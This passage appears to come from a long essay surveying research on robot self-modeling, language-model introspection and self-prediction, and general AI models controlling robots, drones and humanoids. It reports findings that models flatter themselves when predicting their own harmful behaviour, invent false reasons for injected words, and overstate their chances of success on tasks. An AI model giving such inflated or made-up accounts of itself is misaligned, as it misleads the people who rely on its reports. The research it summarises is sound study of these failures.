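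Newer robots learn about their bodies from cameras. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a network that predicts a robot's future states from its first-person video and motor commands. To predict well, the network has to learn the effects of weight, friction and sensor delays without explicit information about them. Separate planning software can then use the same self-model for various goals.

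*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a robot that learned its three-dimensional shape, and how to control it, from ordinary two-dimensional video, much as a person might learn from a mirror. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that one video-based system needed clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and adds software to separate the robot from clutter. *Reconfigurable Robot Identification from Motion Data* (2024) uses movement data alone. Its robot has legs that fit together in many ways, and a network trained on 200,000 arrangements infers the current one from a little movement. The network was extremely accurate in simulation but less accurate in the real world.

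The earlier video systems started with the robot's own body already identified in the picture. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that identifies its own body by checking which of several bodies moves when it sends a command to its motors. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it uses to reach for things and avoid obstacles. The robot therefore distinguishes itself from its surroundings, which the theorems about world models did not require the docking drone to do.

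These robots count against a clean division between specialised machines that use built-in models and general agents that invent their own. Their designers narrowed the problem a great deal by deciding that the robots would model their bodies and what form the model would take. But the 2006 robot still had to experiment to find out how its parts were arranged, as a player has to experiment in an ARC game. Engineers have known for twenty years how to build a machine that discovers its own shape. Driverless taxis don't do this because their makers had no need for it.

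### Is self-description only learned talk?

Language models have no body to discover, but they describe themselves fluently. The main objection to believing these descriptions is that models may have learned to produce them from their training text, which includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts and plenty of writing about how AI models behave. A model could therefore say that it is cautious or unsure without drawing on any information about its own workings.

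To answer this objection, experimenters look for *privileged access*, meaning that a report depends on internal information an outsider doesn't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. It also describes an experiment in which a model failed to show such access. Researchers asked the model to write a "crazy" sentence and then estimate its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model generally gave a high figure whatever the setting was, and a different model that saw only the request and the sentence guessed just as well.

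Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, got a more positive result. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained GPT-4o on the same record of Llama's behaviour. On new prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o managed 31.8 per cent. General knowledge about AI models can't easily explain this gap, because GPT-4o had that knowledge too. But the models could not predict their longer outputs well.

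The gap has at least two modest explanations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Llama could have worked out its answer silently and then reported the relevant feature. A person can predict their answer to "seven times eight" in the same way, by doing the multiplication. This uses inside information without observing one's own thinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, summarises Song and colleagues' explanation that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most.

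Later comparisons disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found that neither model did better on claims about itself than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict what the model will do. The predictions got worse when the explanation came from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

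The evidence is more clearly negative for broad habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured the behaviour of 12 models on nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. The paper then compared several ways of predicting in which situations a model would do this more often, scoring each by correlation, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is useless.

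| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions instead | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
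| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general, but it made the answers more flattering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' predictions of harmful behaviour were 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller models did, though the test was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

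Learned talk explains nearly everything in this experiment. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the result differs from that of Binder and colleagues because a model computes a single answer in one pass through its network, where it can use the information. No single pass represents how often the model gives in to objections over hundreds of conversations. A model that could look up its own record might describe itself accurately, but in the experiment a different model that read the same record made better predictions.

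### Trained habits and inserted concepts

Another way to rule out learned talk is to give a model a new habit without describing the habit to it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained one model to choose risky gambles and another to write insecure code. They then asked simple questions, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The gambling model described its habit correctly in all of its answers, and the coding model in 85 per cent. Models trained to manoeuvre people into saying a particular word were correct in only 56 to 66 per cent.

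However, the mechanism was very simple. Adding one fixed list of numbers to a network's internal activity reproduced almost the whole effect, and the list for gambling had almost nothing in common with the list for insecure code. A general push towards "risk" might make a model both choose the gamble and say the word "risk" without examining its own choices.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a test that such a push would be less likely to pass. The researchers invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences, such as how much each feature of a flat should count. Models learned from 50 choices made for each character, then reported how heavily they were weighting each feature in new decisions. Singh and colleagues accept that the reports were accurate and that the models could not have guessed the weights from general knowledge. But training may have stored the weights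 as facts, so the reports might come from memory rather than from observing the decision.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to change what happens inside a model while leaving the text the same. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded them for a prompt about one word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This left a list of numbers, $v$, that represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, Lindsey added the concept to the activations $h$ at one layer of the network, with strength $\alpha$:

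$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. The prompt was the same in both cases, so learned ways of talking can't explain the difference. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to say yes to any question, by asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, and it still answered no.

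In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey had injected the matching concept just before the word, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a false reason for saying it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own.

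Singh and colleagues doubt that the models in such tests detect anything more specific than an irregularity. They repeated the injection test on open models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's result but often classified these prompts as injected thoughts too. They couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. A one-line rule that reported tampering whenever the activations grew unusually large could also pass the original test.

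*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an open model, Gemma3-27B, detects injections. One group of internal features responds to an injection and suppresses another group that otherwise makes the model deny noticing one. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text lacks this circuit, and it reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Another open model became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

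What a model has learned to say about itself can also hide an ability. When the researchers disabled the part of Gemma's activity that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect training had taught the model to deny having any inner states. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document did more than encourage the model to say yes.

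Even a high detection rate may be weak evidence that a model can model itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for guessing. But a simple statistical classifier could identify the altered sentence from the activations 99.1 per cent of the time, and 37.2 per cent of the time even when the network was untrained. The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report the alteration may still be unable to report how it reached a conclusion or what it is trying to achieve.

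The injection experiments therefore answer the objection only for a few unusual reports, by showing that a model's internal state can affect what it says about itself in a way that learned talk can't explain. They don't show that a model's ordinary statements about its goals and character have the same basis, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that most don't.

### Predicting success and failure

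The most useful thing for an agent to know about itself may be which tasks it will fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones.

The researchers also offered the models a series of nine contracts, which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. If a model's chance of success is $p$, it should expect to earn

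$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1 \text{ dollars},$$

so it should accept only when $p$ is above one half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to turn down more contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even.

Overconfidence can be much worse on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. On the contracts above, such an agent would expect to earn an average of 54 cents per contract but would lose an average of 56. More information didn't reliably improve the agents' estimates. They tended to distinguish successes from failures better before starting than when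 reviewing their finished work. Barkan and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work, instead of asking whether it was correct, gave the most realistic estimates.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice much like the taxi's, between solving a problem themselves and passing it to someone else. The models kept more problems than they could solve, and some kept nearly all of them. The newest models may judge themselves better, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 still overstated their results in Epoch AI's test. Being able to attempt almost any task evidently doesn't make a model reliable at judging when to ask for help. The problem is easier for a taxi, because its engineers know beforehand that every task will be driving and can design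 its requests for help around that.

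## What happens when general models operate robots and drones

In 2026, several groups gave general models control of robots and drones and compared them with specialised software, human programmers or each other. The results depended heavily on the controls the researchers provided. These can let a model write a program for the machine to run, send orders to a controller that already handles walking or flying, or move every joint itself.

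### Writing the machine's software

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* set a surveillance task, in which a small drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which ran the test, divided the task into five steps:

1. Reconstruct: build a three-dimensional model of the office from video and turn it into a flat map of obstacles.
2. Localise: work out from the camera's view where the drone is on the map.
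3. Navigate: plan a path to another room and fly it, correcting for errors on the way.
4. Detect: find the person in the drone's video, using a photo of their face.
5. Follow: keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance.

For each step, a model wrote software, which Andon Labs tested in simulation. Andon measured it against software that its own staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, had written with coding agents. The staff's software completed the whole task on a real drone.

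Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. It reached the standard on every step except reconstruction, where the best result was about 47 per cent of the standard. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than Andon's did, but couldn't get the drone from room to room. Errors in the map caused errors in the drone's position, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway. The trial used one office, few people and low speeds, so it provides little evidence about flying in a crowded street.

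*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes attempts to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics tried it, one with Claude's help and one without. They had to connect to the dog's camera and lidar, and write programs to steer it and to find and retrieve the ball. In the second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361.

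However, Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball. Its program got the robot dog behind the ball but could not nudge the ball accurately. The teams' programs had also failed at this, though people steering the dog by hand had succeeded. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

In both projects the general model did an engineer's job, and a program built for one task then operated the machine. This resembles Drexler's idea of a service that develops other services. The projects show that a general model can produce much of a specialised system, which is a different task from flying the drone.

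The models also relied on tools that people had already built. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools matter by testing 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. Each model wrote a program from ready-made building blocks, and the researchers varied how much each block did. A large block might grasp a named object. With small blocks, the model had to pick the object out of an image, estimate its distance, choose a grip and calculate the joint angles that would put the hand there.

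Success fell steadily as the blocks got smaller. Seven of the researchers wrote and debugged programs with the same blocks, and their programs worked 88.5 per cent of the time on average. No model matched that rate with a single attempt at the small blocks.

The gap narrowed when models made their own building blocks. The researchers collected the models' successful programs and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out recurring functions, which gave a library of nine. They combined the library with parallel attempts and a written account of what had changed after each action. The resulting system, CaP-Agent0, equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favoured CaP-Agent0, because it could detect a failure and try again, while each human program ran once. Still, models can evidently supply large building blocks too.

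### Moving the joints or directing a controller

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models several kinds of control over the same machines. The hardest machine was a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, lying collapsed on the floor. No model got it to stand up, whether the model set the forces on the joints directly, wrote a control program or trained a small network to control it. A four-legged robot was easier, and the best programs balanced it for nearly two seconds.

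The models did better with a pretrained walking controller, which let them move the four-legged robot with simple commands to go forwards, go sideways or turn. On 11 navigation tasks, such as finding a marked table or getting through a maze, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 54 points out of 100.

The clearest comparison used a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When general models controlled the arm's movements directly, the best succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives a success rate of 86 per cent for MolmoAct, a specialised *vision-language-action model*. Developers make such a model by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots until it outputs movements.

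Berman and colleagues then put general models in charge of MolmoAct, letting them accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. The general models did far better than they had alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without them. Mythos Preview lost points by overriding movements that would have worked. There were also three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself. Mythos Preview solved a significant share of those, so its readiness to interfere, which had hurt it on familiar tasks, may have helped there.

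### Flying a drone one decision at a time

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten models make every decision during a flight. Their benchmark, DroneCATS, shows the model a camera image and offers four actions: fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare arrival. Ordinary flight software carries out the chosen action. To succeed, the model must declare arrival while the drone is close to its target and can see it. Some targets move, and some start out of view.

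| Model | Reached the target (simulation) | Succeeded (simulation) | Seconds per decision | Succeeded (real drone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.5% | 64.4% | 3.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.2% | 46.2% | 2.9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.1% | 21.2% | 1.4 | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 26.2% | 0% | 0.6 | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, trained on drone actions | 32.5% | 31.2% | 0.6 | 55% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reached its targets more often than Claude Opus 5 but usually failed to declare that it had arrived. Small models like it may have lost track of the rule that they had to declare arrival, rather than misjudged the distance. Across nine models, the share of arrivals they declared correlated closely with their scores on a separate test of obeying standing instructions. Models smaller than Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed to reach their targets.

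Training on drone actions fixed this for Cosmos3-Edge-2B, which then declared nearly every arrival. It succeeded in 11 of 20 real flights, slightly more than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which succeeded in 9. Its lead came entirely from moving targets, where it succeeded in five of ten flights and Gemini in none. With stationary targets, Gemini succeeded nine times and Cosmos3-Edge-2B six.

### A humanoid that cannot do the laundry

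In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested nine models on a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code they had written, much as in the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. They then did each task ten times in new rooms with different lighting and details.

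GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages in its way. But in 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine. No specialised system took this test, so the results don't show how far general models are behind one.

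### How quickly direct control improved

The finding that models mostly fail at direct control soon became outdated for robot arms. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the testing group Robocurve had it place a block in a bowl by controlling an arm directly. Astra succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Fable 5, according to Understanding Robots.

Researchers at Nvidia then tested Astra on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark that Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) designed to test robots in settings absent from their training. Astra had no extra training on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that it succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time when it worked in a continuous coding session and 66.3 per cent when it only chose the movements. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0 per cent, though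 Nvidia did not run that model in the same trial.

A high average score can hide uneven abilities. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging numbered tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that needed precision. The best specialised models were better at precision and worse when the meaning of the task varied, so a couple more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

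Astra also needed less help from human-made building blocks. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a trial by the data company Toloka in which Astra controlled a two-armed robot from camera images. It picked the right object 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for conventional robot software. On an easier test, where Astra worked from text descriptions and had to choose from a menu of ready-made motions, it scored only 25 per cent. The text may explain part of that drop, but a menu also rules out any movement its designer didn't think of. Fu and colleagues had warned that large blocks limit models in this way, even though their own, older models did better with them.

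### Delay

A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers $100{,}000 / 3{,}600 \approx 27.8$ metres each second. If the model driving it thinks for two seconds, the car travels

$$27.8 \times 2 \approx 56 \text{ metres}$$

before it responds to anything new, and only then does it begin to brake. The table applies the same calculation to decision times from the robot and drone trials. None of these systems was driving a car.

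| System | Time per decision | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra choosing movements on RoboLab | 18.56 s | 516 m |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash flying a drone | 3.5 s | 97 m |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B flying a drone | 0.6 s | 17 m |
| π0, an early vision-language-action model | 0.073 s | 2 m |

The racing drone MonoRace, which reached about the same speed as this car, moved less than 6 centimetres between commands. Walking robots also need fast decisions. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would have to make about 83 decisions a second to control the legs in real time, but the models they tested took between two and a half and five seconds per decision. They therefore paused the simulation while a model produced each decision, so their scores for direct control of legged robots measure what a much faster model might do.

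Robot arms suit today's models better than legs or cars do, partly because an arm can hold still while the model computes its next action. Understanding Robots lists several public demonstrations of Astra, including one in which it drove a car in a parking lot. That demonstration is the closest of these to a taxi's job, but a car in a parking lot can also stop to wait for the model.

Engineers can hide some of the delay by having the model send several commands at once. In a task that required standing three bottles upright, Robocurve did this with Astra and also let it adjust the arms' speed. Laurente-Ticong reports that, with the same model, successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. However, a robot working through a list of commands is acting on out-of-date information about its surroundings. That doesn't matter when it is handling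 a bottle on a table, but a car controlled this way could fail to react to a child stepping into the road.

### Perception, fine movement and reliability

Many of the failures started with a model failing to locate the robot. In Berman and colleagues' trials with a real four-legged robot, no model managed to guide it round a loop of office corridors using vision alone. Some models missed the opening to a corridor, and others turned too far and went back the way they came. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

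Small pieces of information helped the models a great deal. A compass reading improved navigation for every model. A pointer that identified the object at a chosen spot and gave its distance raised Mythos Preview's success with the arm from 6 to 32 per cent on one set of tasks. Coloured depth maps made little difference. A self-driving taxi constantly gets such information from its lidar, its stored map and its position estimate, so some of its advantage comes from equipment that engineers could also give to a general model.

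Models seem to be getting better at using images. The older models in *CaP-X* did worse when they received camera images than when they had only the output of their own programs. Berman and colleagues found that older Claude models did better with a written description of the scene than with a picture, but newer ones did slightly better with the picture, which suggests they were using information in the images that the description left out.

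Fine movement is a separate problem, because a model can locate a plate correctly and still drop it. In the humanoid test, models succeeded in putting a box on a shelf only by pressing it between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers. That method doesn't work for a sock. In an extra trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, though the instructions said it was fragile. Models can learn from text that china breaks, but text contains much less about how hard a particular robot's fingers should squeeze it.

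Reliability is the hardest of these to measure. In *Project Pilot*, models reached the standard on four of the five steps in at least one run out of ten, but on average even Fable 5 reached it on only three. Average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. Astra's perfect scores on the humanoid tasks come from only ten attempts each, and a robot that failed one time in four would succeed ten times in a row in about 6 per cent of such tests. Waymo's taxis have had about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, and no trial of a general model has run long enough to show whether its serious failures are nearly as rare.

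### From specialised robots towards general ones

Robot makers used to train a separate model for each task, but according to Epoch AI, every leading company working on household and complex industrial jobs now starts from a broadly trained model. One of the best documented of these models is π0.7, made by Physical Intelligence.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot model turns a request into movement. One network breaks the request, such as "clean the kitchen", into steps like "open the fridge door". A world model can then generate an image of the scene as it should look after the step, including the gripper's position. The main model takes in the step, this image and the camera images, and a smaller network attached to it outputs 50 small movements. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, which takes half a second or less on most of the robots, and then queries the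 model again.

Its training data included both good demonstrations and failures. The researchers labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, so the model could learn what bad work looks like without copying it. When they run the model, they ask it for top quality and no mistakes. With this method, a single model matched specialised versions the company had trained separately to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. It was faster than the specialised versions at building boxes and folding the hardest laundry.

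Some of the model's skills also transferred to new situations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no laundry folding on that robot. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who averaged 375 hours of experience operating robots but were trying the task on those arms for the first time. The training data did include the arms doing other tasks and a smaller robot folding laundry, but folding with the industrial arms required different movements because of their size and position.

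When simply asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 got only partway through. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained the network that chooses steps on these coaching sessions, and the robot could do the task by itself. When they searched the training data for air fryers, they found only two recordings of a robot closing one and some related footage from a public collection.

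Another test of generality is to change the instructions. Fu and colleagues gave an earlier model, π0.5, familiar scenes with a new request, such as putting the frying pan, rather than the coffee pot, on the stove. It succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, while CaP-Agent0 managed between 14 and 18 per cent. The specialised models had largely learned what usually happens in a given scene. π0.7 was much better than its predecessors at following instructions that went against such patterns, for instance when the researchers asked it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish with the dishes. An earlier robot model could therefore fail at a new goal even though it had an input for that goal, because training had taught it to ignore the input.

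Generalist reports that its GEN-1.5 model can learn a task from one demonstration. When paper covered the bowl it was supposed to put a block in, the model removed the paper without being asked. Claude Opus 5 did the same by controlling a robot directly, but it took seven minutes, while the specialised model took seven seconds. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This shows that the robot can do one factory job dependably, which the general models have yet to do, but not that it can take on an unfamiliar job.

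### Two layers in one machine

Most of these systems have a slow part that interprets the situation and a fast part that moves the machine. Waymo's taxi already pairs a fast encoder with a slower vision-language model. *CaP-X* recommends a similar split, in which a coding agent manages the task and a specialised model controls the motors, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*.

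The drone trials suggest that when a general model directs a specialised controller inside one robot, the difference between general and specialised systems remains inside the machine. Park and colleagues had models command four drones, each with its own pilot model, and compared this with having one model fly all four. Directing and flying were separate skills in these trials. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded 93 per cent of the time as a commander and 50 per cent as the pilot of all four. Training on drone actions made Cosmos3-Edge-2B the best pilot of a single real drone but cut its success as a commander from 33 to 3 per cent.

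Some evidence also suggests that the split is mainly a matter of speed. The two layers of π0.7 have the same basic architecture and differ in what they learned. Astra, which is far too slow to control most robots, outscored specialised models on RoboLab when time didn't count. If models of Astra's ability became a hundred times faster, engineers might have less reason to keep a separate controller. However, the precision tasks in RoboDojo suggest that speed alone would not be enough.

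A layered machine's abilities also depend on the commands its lower layer accepts. Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving taxi to help look for a lost dog. A general model could understand the request, and the driving system could in principle go slowly round the block. But Waymo's vision-language model only supplies hints about the scene, and the driving system accepts only a destination. A more capable upper layer wouldn't change that. Developers would have to give the upper layer a command for a slow search, and then establish that the car could carry one out safely.

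### Robot-use agents

Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that general models may soon operate robots the way they already operate calculators, web browsers and whole computers. Companies now usually put a model on board each type of robot and adapt it to that type, which slows progress. A general model runs in a data centre and needs only access to the robot's sensors and motors. Any robot with an internet connection could then gain new abilities through a software update alone. Isola thinks "a car might be as easily controlled as a factory arm."

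His claim is about how fast abilities would spread, and he concedes that dedicated systems still perform far better. He also accepts that delay and reliability are limits, though he expects engineers to overcome them. OpenAI acted on a similar view when it disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, on the grounds that general models had proved directly applicable to robots. It was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is weak evidence about the technology.

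Several roboticists disagree with parts of this view. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the researchers behind *CaP-X*, thinks robots will still need small specialised models that run on board without a network. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, points out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to fit in a robot. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs a robotics company, says that such companies have experience from robots working in real factories, which AI laboratories may lack. Price is also an obstacle, since Astra's more successful method in Nvidia's test cost about $36 per completed task.

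Shi's objection seems strongest for cars and drones. A robot arm that loses its connection can stop, but a car on a freeway or a drone in the air has to keep controlling itself, so it needs a competent system on board no matter what directs it from outside. Cars also face a legal obstacle. California makes manufacturers certify an operating domain, and a model in a data centre that could drive any connected car would have no such domain unless someone defined one for each car and built the car to enforce it. Isola adds that hackers could exploit the connection to take control of a physical machine.
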